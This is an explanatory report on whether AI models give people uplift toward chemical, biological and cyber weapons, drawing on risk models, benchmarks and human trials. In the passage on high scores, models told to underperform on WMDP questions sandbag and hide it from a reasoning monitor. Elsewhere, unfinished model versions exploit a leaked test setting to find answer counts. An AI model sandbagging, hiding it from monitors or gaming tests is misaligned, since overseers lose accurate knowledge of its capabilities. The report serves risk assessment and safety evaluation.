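# Whether AI systems can help people make chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and why some attacks are hard to defend against

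## What would it mean for an AI system to help someone make a weapon?

General-purpose AI systems answer questions, write computer code and work through tasks in almost any subject. Scientists use them to interpret experiments, and programmers use them to find faults in software. Much of this help is dual-use, meaning that it can serve legitimate work or someone who wants to cause harm. The concern covers chemical weapons, which poison people directly; biological weapons, which combine a germ or toxin with a means of spreading it; and cyber weapons, which are programs or series of commands that break into or damage computers.

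In 2025 several large AI developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Safeguards are measures that developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help. It is unclear from the developers' wording what "help" would consist of.

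Someone who says that an AI model can help make a weapon may mean any of three things. They may mean that the model has the knowledge or skill the task needs, which examinations and practice tasks measure. They may mean that the model gives the help when asked and no safeguard stops it, which testers check by sending harmful requests to the version the public uses. Or they may mean that the model's answer brings a person closer to a working weapon, which only a comparison between people who have the model and people who do not can measure.

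A model may contain a great deal of information about virology and still refuse to discuss the dangerous parts. The protection this refusal offers depends on how the developer releases the model, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies its estimate of harm by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for a model that the public reaches through the developer's servers, below 1 for a model with restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights.

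A model may also answer in full without helping the person make a weapon, because they already knew the answer, could have looked it up, or have no laboratory in which to use it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes this point about the biological tests that developers run on their models, arguing that a worrying score alone is not enough to determine how much the risk of an attack has risen.

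### Uplift and the baseline

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more someone can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them, such as internet search. An uplift study gives two groups the same task, lets only one of them use the AI system, and compares the results. If 30 of 100 people finish a task with the internet alone, and 36 of another 100 finish it with the internet and a chatbot, the baseline is 30 percent and the uplift is 6 percentage points.

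The choice of baseline matters, and developers have not agreed on one. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyber risk compares harm with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's 2025 thresholds depend on what the model can do and name no comparison. Baselines also go out of date. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) asked experts how far eight maturing technologies in the life sciences could lower the barriers for non-state groups. Any such change alters what people can do without a chatbot. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) added that uncertain biological data and differences between places make it hard to set a credible baseline.

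*A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, an online essay, argues that capability is better treated as a matter of how much effort a task takes than as a yes or no. This is its answer to sceptics, who often say that anything a chatbot can tell a terrorist is already on the internet. A person who could find and understand forty scientific papers may give up after three. A system that picks out the right five changes what that person does, even though it reveals no secret. This help matters only if the reading was what held the person back.

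Uplift therefore depends on what the attacker can already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes a ladder on which every attacker already has some rungs, AI adds others, and some stay missing. A novice with no training in the field lacks most of the rungs, and can gain a great deal while remaining far from the top. A trained person, such as a working biologist or programmer, lacks fewer, so a modest gain may be enough to reach the top. A state can hire experts and build laboratories, so it probably gains mostly speed. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or brings in novices.

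### The steps of an attack and what blocks them

Analysts describe a biological attack as a chain of steps. Someone must form the intent and hold to it, plan the attack, obtain materials and equipment, produce a working weapon, and deliver it to the target. A chemical attack follows the same outline. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) uses five such steps, but warns that a single chain may oversimplify real plots and that some plots skip steps.

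Lack of knowledge stops many people at the planning step, and this is the barrier that an AI system lowers most directly by explaining things. Tacit skill, the practical ability people learn by doing, is harder to pass on because written instructions do not fully convey it. Two people can follow the same protocol in a wet lab, a laboratory for handling physical samples, and only the practised one will notice early that something has gone wrong.

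Writers on biosecurity have underrated this barrier before. In 2008 one imagined practically anybody being able to create new organisms in a home garage. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) listed the idea that amateur biology would equip bioterrorists as one of the field's myths. AI could still differ from the kits and courses of that period because it responds to the individual user. Bengio and colleagues note that current systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and troubleshoot by video and audio. They also cite experts who think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices.

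The evidence on motive is more contested. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus (2025) count only about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. They think the number is low chiefly because the weapons have little military use, and they expect only apocalyptic groups to seek pandemic-level harm. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits and argues that many people would be motivated if the means were widely available. Making such weapons easier to build would therefore change little if Cross and Carus are right, but a lot if the essay is. The small number of past attacks is consistent with both explanations. However, Cross and Carus argue mainly from the behaviour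 of states, while the essay is about poorly resourced groups and individuals, so each may be right about its own subject.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had an apocalyptic motive, money and members trained in science. It attempted anthrax attacks in 1993, but investigators found no one who had caught the disease. Motive and money had been enough for the early steps of its biological effort, but the cult failed at production and delivery. Its chemical weapon also fell short of what it had planned, but still did great harm. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts the number of people killed or injured in all the cult's attacks above 1,000.

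The Soviet Union got past the same barriers through scale. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes, ran much of its secret programme from the 1970s. Cross and Carus estimate that the whole Soviet effort employed tens of thousands of people over more than six decades, and they regard it as an exception. Most state programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. It is hard to judge how much of the Soviet effort was necessary, since the programme aimed at weapons for large-scale war and a small group might settle for much less. But a chatbot does not supply staff, institutes or decades of practice.

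### Multiplying the steps

If every step must succeed, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of the steps. Anterola and colleagues call this an AND-gate. They define each chance on the condition that all earlier steps have succeeded, so the multiplication holds even where one step depends on another. They then calculate:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

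An AI system can raise any of the three terms. It might lead more people to try, make each attempt more likely to work, or make a successful attack worse. The table uses invented numbers to show how AI changes the chance of success. In the second column of figures, AI doubles the chances of completing the planning and materials steps. The last two columns repeat the comparison for an attacker who has almost no chance of producing the weapon.

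| Step | Without AI | With AI | Production near zero, without AI | Production near zero, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Production | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole chain | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 |

If AI help doubles the chance of success at two steps, the chance of completing every step quadruples, from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, expected deaths rise from 10 a year to 40. Where production is nearly impossible, the same help also quadruples expected deaths, but only from one per century to one every 25 years. Knowing that AI quadruples a risk is therefore of little use without knowing how large the risk was to begin with.

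The overall chance of success cannot exceed the chance of completing the least likely step. If production succeeds 2 times in 10,000, then perfect help with every other step cannot raise the overall chance above 2 in 10,000. The benefit of help with a single step is also limited. Flawless planning advice would raise the first attacker's chance of planning successfully from 0.2 to 1, which would raise the overall chance only from 0.001 to 0.005.

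Small gains can still compound if they occur at every step. Walsh took scores from an OpenAI study in which 100 people wrote answers to five tasks, half of them with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone. He treated the scores as chances of success, multiplied them along the chain and assumed 100,000 deaths if an attack worked. Expected deaths came to 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, although OpenAI's researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. An average gain of only about 28 percent per step produces that 3.4-fold increase over five steps. The death figures are hypothetical, and the calculation treats a good written answer as a completed step, so it leaves out tacit skill and materials.

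### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled an attack as a chain of steps to ask whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with many. They assumed that there are a great many weak actors and a handful of powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. In their model, if an attack occurred, a powerful actor was the likely culprit despite the far larger number of weak ones, but with fewer steps, weak actors quickly became the more likely culprits.

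A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 30 percent chance of succeeding at each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90 percent chance. If the attack takes five steps, about 2.4 weak actors and 5.9 strong ones would be expected to succeed. If it takes three, the expected numbers are 27 and 7.3. Each extra step cuts the weak group's successes by 70 percent and the strong group's by 10 percent, so a long chain stops a much larger share of the weak actors.

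*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, a 2026 paper, applies this result to ESM3, a biological design tool (an AI model trained on biological data that proposes proteins or genetic sequences). The paper argues that such a tool can matter even if it cannot change the outcome on its own. In the paper's assessment, which it calls subjective, ESM3 could make four of seven steps easier and so in effect shorten the chain. Sandberg and Nelson found that where steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one sets the main limit, so the conclusion also requires that none of the other three steps is close to impossible.

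In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) believes that the hardest step in making a new agent that spreads by itself across the world is finding out how it would behave outside a laboratory. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He sees no way for AI to calculate the answer, because the missing data have to come from the outside world, and he concludes that only highly resourced actors could succeed. His estimate rests on argument, not measurement. It also leaves out smaller attacks with known agents, which could still kill many people.

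### Why a computer attack has a shorter chain

A computer attack avoids most of the physical steps of making a chemical or biological weapon, because a working program is itself the weapon. An attacker can run the code a model writes, read the error message and try again within minutes, without a wet lab or regulated materials. A model that writes a working attack program has therefore carried out the production step, rather than only describing it as it would a laboratory procedure. The attacker must still get into a particular target, avoid notice and turn access into money or damage.

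Some of those steps can be completed in more than one way. Anterola and colleagues treat entry into a network as an OR-gate, meaning that either a deceptive message or a software flaw is enough. If each route works 30 percent of the time and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. Attackers also benefit from repetition. An attack with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, tried against 1,000 independent targets, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders can lower that figure by sharing warnings. A biological attacker would have to repeat physical work for every attempt.

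Cyber and biological attacks differ just as much in the number of attempts and the harm per success. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 per complaint. Most losses are modest, but attempts are so common that even a slight rise in the success rate would mean many more successful attacks. Biological attacks are so rare that there is little history from which to estimate their frequency, and a single success could kill thousands. Anterola and colleagues had rough figures for their cyber model, many of them their own assumptions, but they judged the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical threshold.

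## What do AI systems know about biology and chemistry that a weapon maker could use?

Developers find out what a model knows about biology and chemistry mainly through written tests called benchmarks. Specialists write a fixed set of questions with known answers, a program marks the model's replies, and human experts often answer the same questions for comparison. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow direct comparison between companies. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the safety reports of eight developers and found that benchmarks made up around 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The most common benchmarks in those reports were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, which differ considerably in difficulty and in how closely they resemble laboratory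 work.

### How the tests work

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that was designed for anyone to use. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Asking directly about dangerous facts would have meant publishing them, so the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Specialists removed any question they thought sensitive, and two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive material.

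Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private set. The two models they tried scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, which is some evidence that the proxy works. But the public questions are fairly easy for current models. Each has four options, so guessing yields 25 percent. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, already scored 65.5 percent on the biology part in 2024. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 82 percent for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz.

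LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers the everyday work of a biology research assistant, such as reading papers, interpreting figures and handling genetic sequences. Its ProtocolQA part has 108 questions. For each one, the question writers added a serious mistake to a published laboratory procedure and described the failed result. The test-taker must say how to fix the procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that planted mistakes resemble real ones, and note that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model of September 2026, testers removed the answer options and required a short written answer, which is harder. LAB-Bench's successor has also switched to written answers, according to *K-Bench* (2026).

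The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists wrote questions about experiments that had gone wrong, aiming for problems that a web search would not solve. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The test-taker gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024.

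This way of marking also makes experts look worse than they are. Suppose each question had six statements, and an expert judged each one correctly 78 percent of the time, independently of the others. The expert would get all six right only about 23 percent of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judged each statement correctly 91 percent of the time would get all six right about 57 percent of the time. The model's score would be two and a half times the expert's, although it would be only 13 percentage points more accurate on each statement.

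### Models beside experts

SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to take a test created by Götting and colleagues. Using the internet, the virologists scored 22.1 percent on average on questions in their own specialties. Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of the virologists on such questions. GPT-6 Astra is further ahead of the virologists than o3 was. The table shows its results on the four tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help a novice in the laboratory.

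| Test | Questions | Expert score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio) | 322 | 22.1% average; about 31% at the 80th percentile | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 54% at the 80th percentile | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% by consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | 48.4% | 63.5% |

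The expert scores are calculated in different ways. An 80th-percentile score is the level that one expert in five exceeds. A consensus score uses the most common expert answer to each question, which removes individual mistakes and so makes the score harder to beat. The expert groups are also small, with 19 scientists for OpenAI's comparison on ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. Biologists created TroubleshootingBench by writing down procedures they had used and adding realistic errors. It is unclear why a model that beats most experts on obscure virology falls short of good experts on well-known procedures, though the different question formats and expert groups may partly explain it.

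The same test can also have different versions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Virology Capabilities Test of 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. A model that takes the text-only version answers only the remaining 107, on which experts score 21.1 percent. Its score doesn't measure performance on the full test, even if results from both versions appear under the same name.

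Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology questions. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. It scores 50 percent if refusals count as wrong, as they normally do. It scores 71 percent if the testers leave refusals out, as SecureBio does, and 80 percent if they count refusals as correct, as OpenAI does to get a cautious upper limit. A developer could accurately report any of the three scores.

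A later model, GPT-Rosalind-6, provides a check on that upper limit. OpenAI gives this biology model only to approved organisations. It has the same weights (learned internal settings) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent and answered 78.3 percent correctly, while Astra refused 29.2 percent and answered 63.3 percent correctly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Most of the gap between Astra and the experts on that test therefore came from refusals. With refusals counted as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 reached 85 percent, so the 90 percent limit for Astra was probably about five points too high.

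Scores have not risen on every test. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and recorded its highest result yet on the Virology Capabilities Test, 57.8 percent. On a second test, about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons, Astra scored 65.9 percent and its predecessor 66.5 percent. On a third, called World Class Bio, Astra scored 61.6 percent and its predecessor 67.6 percent. OpenAI later lowered Astra's World Class Bio score to 59.2 percent, Infobae reports, because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not.

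GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that scores fell slightly on tests of help for novices and rose slightly on harder tests of biological design. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes mixed changes and no clear jump. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows a clearer trend over a longer period. Its index, which combines several biology benchmarks, rises across successive generations of models even when refusals count against them.

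Anthropic's position is similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model, as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. Much of its testing therefore no longer measures what a novice could learn. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, says that Anthropic now concentrates on whether a model could replace or speed up expert researchers. Google DeepMind has published less. Ho and Berg judged its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to be less comprehensive than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

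### What a high score leaves open

Li and colleagues warned that a low score on their test is more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps.

The first half of that argument depends on the model answering as well as it can. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, and their accuracy dropped from 84.8 percent to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. The models were following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that they underperform without being told to, but it does make a low score less reassuring than it was in 2024.

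Saturation is a more ordinary problem. Once nearly every model answers a question correctly, the question no longer helps to tell the models apart. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated but the Virology Capabilities Test was not. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests in the table for the same reason. One of them is TroubleshootingBench, on which Astra's plain score is below 50 percent, so a test can apparently stop being useful well before any model gets full marks.

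Researchers at the policy institute RAND have tried to find out which benchmark questions are still useful. By mid-2025, RAND's earlier studies had together covered more than 30 language models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) then applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many tasks no longer provide information about models' abilities. Recent gains came mostly on the difficult tasks, which theory also links most closely to real risks. A benchmark's average score can hide these gains because scores on the easy questions change little.

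The most important objection is that written tests do not involve any physical work. Ho and Berg distinguish tacit skill that a person could in principle put into words from manual skill that comes only with practice. Multiple-choice questions can test only the first kind, and they do not test whether someone could obtain a laboratory without attracting notice. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists who discuss the risk do not rank it far above other obstacles. They still concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that amateurs could build biological weapons with a chatbot's help, although they could not rule it out.

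Even in written tests, models do less well as the work becomes more open-ended. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a set of research tasks, each of which a model passes by earning at least 70 percent of the marks. The best models were relatively good at summarising and interpreting evidence, but their pass rates remained modest. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes newer tests of this sort. In one, which uses 21 results from seven academics, the model estimates whether an unpublished experiment will support a hypothesis. In another, it plans and carries out work on three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. These tests are closer to what a scientist does, but a simulation leaves out the spills, contaminated samples and faulty equipment that make laboratory work hard.

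### Biological design tools

A chatbot mostly repeats what people have already written, so the concern is that it gives more people access to existing knowledge. A biological design tool can propose a sequence that nobody has written before, and might increase the harm that the worst possible agent could do.

Design tools can be small, so a rule that covers only the largest models would miss some of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) that outperformed one with 40 billion.

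The best-known result so far concerns bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. By August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete bacteriophage genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. The institutions described this as the first time generative AI had helped to design a whole functional genome. A genome is much harder to design than a single protein because its genes have to work together.

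A more sceptical view is that such tools improve or vary known designs and do not invent viruses from nothing. The bacteriophage work fits this view reasonably well. The researchers used a natural bacteriophage as their template and tested the designs in the laboratory to learn which ones worked. Bacteriophages also have small genomes and are easy to grow and test. A virus that infects people has to get past an immune system and spread between hosts, and models have little data to learn from about how a change in sequence affects either ability.

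However, the sceptical view is mainly about novelty, and an agent can be dangerous without being novel. A tool that could only vary known viruses would still matter if it reliably made them more harmful. That depends on how well it can predict the effect of a change before anyone tests it, and there is some direct evidence on this.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on four prediction tasks, built on experimental data, to judge whether it could help an expert create a new kind of threat. In one task, Astra received 5,000 variants of the protein shell of a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells, along with their measured performance. It then had to rank 1,100 other variants by how well each would assemble. Astra scored 0.528 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation to the correct one. A freely available design model scored 0.288 without help, and OpenAI had set 0.600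 as the level that would cause concern. Astra also fell short on the other three tasks. One was to predict how bacteriophages and the DNA of their hosts would change over 30 days, and Astra failed even with several specialised design tools.

These results suggest that current systems are somewhat useful for design but not yet reliable enough to replace experiments. The marks are tentative, since OpenAI set three of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to revise them. One of the older tests was also flawed, because the name of a setting in the test computer revealed how many correct answers each question had, and some unfinished versions of the model detected this.

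Until recently, a person needed programming skill and some knowledge of biology to install a design tool, prepare its data and interpret the output. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, may remove part of that barrier. SecureBio asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from the papers that described them. A version of GPT-6 Astra without safety training reached 83 percent of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69 percent for its predecessor. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could produce designable proteins within the set limits on time and computing power. "Designable" normally means that a protein passed a computer check, which doesn't guarantee that it would work.

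The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that non-specialists can now run these tools. SecureBio tested an agent on a task that specialists had defined. A novice would have to choose a sensible goal and notice when the answer was wrong. They would then still need to make and test the resulting sequence.

### The thin evidence on chemistry

The most widely cited result in chemistry is from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al.) reported that a specialised model for finding new medicines could also propose toxic molecules. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 candidates that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of them, and the experiment did not address how someone would produce them. An attacker who wanted a nerve agent could already choose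 from the known ones.

Little public evidence has appeared since. The version of WMDP that Amazon used has 408 chemistry questions and 1,273 biology questions. Nova 2.0 Lite answered 71 percent of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 66 and 63 percent for two earlier Amazon models, but Krishna and colleagues give no expert score for comparison. They also tested whether the model could recognise 105 chemicals from pictures of their structure and decline to discuss the dangerous ones. It scored between the two earlier models. A separate study with human participants found that the model was below Amazon's threshold for chemical weapons.

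Other developers publish less about chemistry. All ten tests that OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra's "biological and chemical" rating are about biology. OpenAI says biological attacks could be more severe, so it tests biology first and applies the results to both fields. In one of its system cards, Anthropic gives chemical risks part of a page and biological risks several pages. Developers may be withholding some details deliberately, since a detailed chemistry test could help an attacker.

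It is unclear how well tests of biology knowledge can substitute for tests of chemistry knowledge. Knowing how to rescue a failed virus culture is little help with a chemical reaction. Li and colleagues expected a chemical attacker to struggle with buying materials and controlling reactions outside a proper laboratory, and virology questions cover neither problem. OpenAI's ordering makes sense if the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible. It fits less well with the record of Aum Shinrikyo, whose chemical attack killed people after its anthrax attacks had failed.

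## Does access to an AI system let people do what they could not do before?

Written tests show how a model answers questions framed by specialists. A person without that training may ask the wrong question, fail to notice a bad answer or fail to act on a good one. So since 2023, researchers have run trials in which some people work with an AI model and others have only the internet.

The evidence that AI helps people is stronger for computer tasks than for laboratory work. On computer tasks, novices with AI have done several times better than novices without it. In the only large laboratory trial, about as many people finished the work with AI as without it, but so few finished in either group that a substantial benefit remains possible.

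### Attack plans on paper

The first trials compared written plans. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

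*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value of that comparison as 0.64 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). If the chatbots had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about 64 times in 100. That is not evidence that the groups were equal, because with 15 teams, a single very able or very weak one could shift the result. Some teams also struggled with the models' refusals, because RAND used the public versions.

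OpenAI's study from the same year, whose scores Walsh multiplied along a chain of steps, was larger, with 100 participants. Half were biologists with PhDs and half were students with some training in biology. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the improvement in accuracy as mild at most.

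The experts' larger gain could mean that trained people make better use of a chatbot. It could also be due to chance, since each comparison involved only about 50 people. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, published a much larger planning study. They recruited 527 people with at most a little education in the relevant science (the group sizes they list add up to 531). Participants planned attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear scenario, planned to smuggle material. One group planned without the AI model, another used it from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

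Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved both new plans and revised ones. Each gain also had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science of the plans, but its gain on the practical side of revised plans came close to the threshold.

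A model can therefore fall short of the rule for uplift and still help people somewhat. Expert-quality answers also don't prove uplift by themselves. The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 69 percent of the chemical cases and 19 percent of the biological ones, yet the model did not meet the rule in either field. Amazon changed the model before its wider release, and it scored below the thresholds in every field when retested. Nobody tried to carry out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

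### Novices at a computer

Computer-based tasks have right answers, so researchers do not have to rely on experts' guesses. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks, and those with AI could consult several leading models from the first half of 2025.

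Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from about 5 percent among novices with only the internet to over 17 percent among those with AI. This is a large effect, an increase of about three and a half times. They also report that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), because multiplying odds of 5 to 95 by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 percent.

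On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it. Expert virologists had scored about 22 percent. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3 percent and the experts scored 32.5 percent. The virology test's all-or-nothing marking exaggerates such gaps, but novices with AI were also closer to the correct answers on a measure that gave partial credit.

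AI showed no benefit in one task set, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 58.2 percent without AI and 53.4 percent with it. Both groups had received the scientific paper that contained the key information. Zhang and colleagues think that participants therefore had to read and understand the information rather than search for it. If so, much of AI's benefit on such a task comes from finding the right document, and that advantage disappears once everyone has it. The evidence for this is limited because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

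Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 percent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The abstract makes the stronger claim that participants reported little difficulty, but someone who doesn't mention a refusal may still have met one. Some test questions may also be harmless enough that no safeguard should block them. The paper's percentages for participants' behaviour all correspond to whole numbers out of 77, although the study had 57 participants, so the percentages probably count some people more than once. The finding is a reason to doubt the safeguards of mid-2025, but it does not measure how often they failed.

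The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent, nearly twice as much as novices who could consult it. Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45 percent of the time, and those without it about 35 percent.

The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, and most of them were staff paid by the hour. Some participants had experience testing AI models, which a typical novice would lack. A few found questions from two of the task sets online. None of this is likely to explain the whole effect, but the size of the gain could be quite different for other people.

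### Novices in a laboratory

Trials in a real laboratory are rare. Before 2026, the public ones were short or had no more than ten participants. In one pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten novices to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A trial this small can detect only a large effect. If ten people are split evenly into two groups, one group needs at least four more successes than the other to reach the usual threshold for significance. The pilot also showed that wrong answers from the AI could delay people.

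Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial 15 times as large, with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial measured what the models could contribute with the companies' safety classifiers off.

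The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which method and materials to use. The tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants first did a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, and then three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot spread by itself. A fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

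Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The table gives the success rates as numbers of people, and a ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better.

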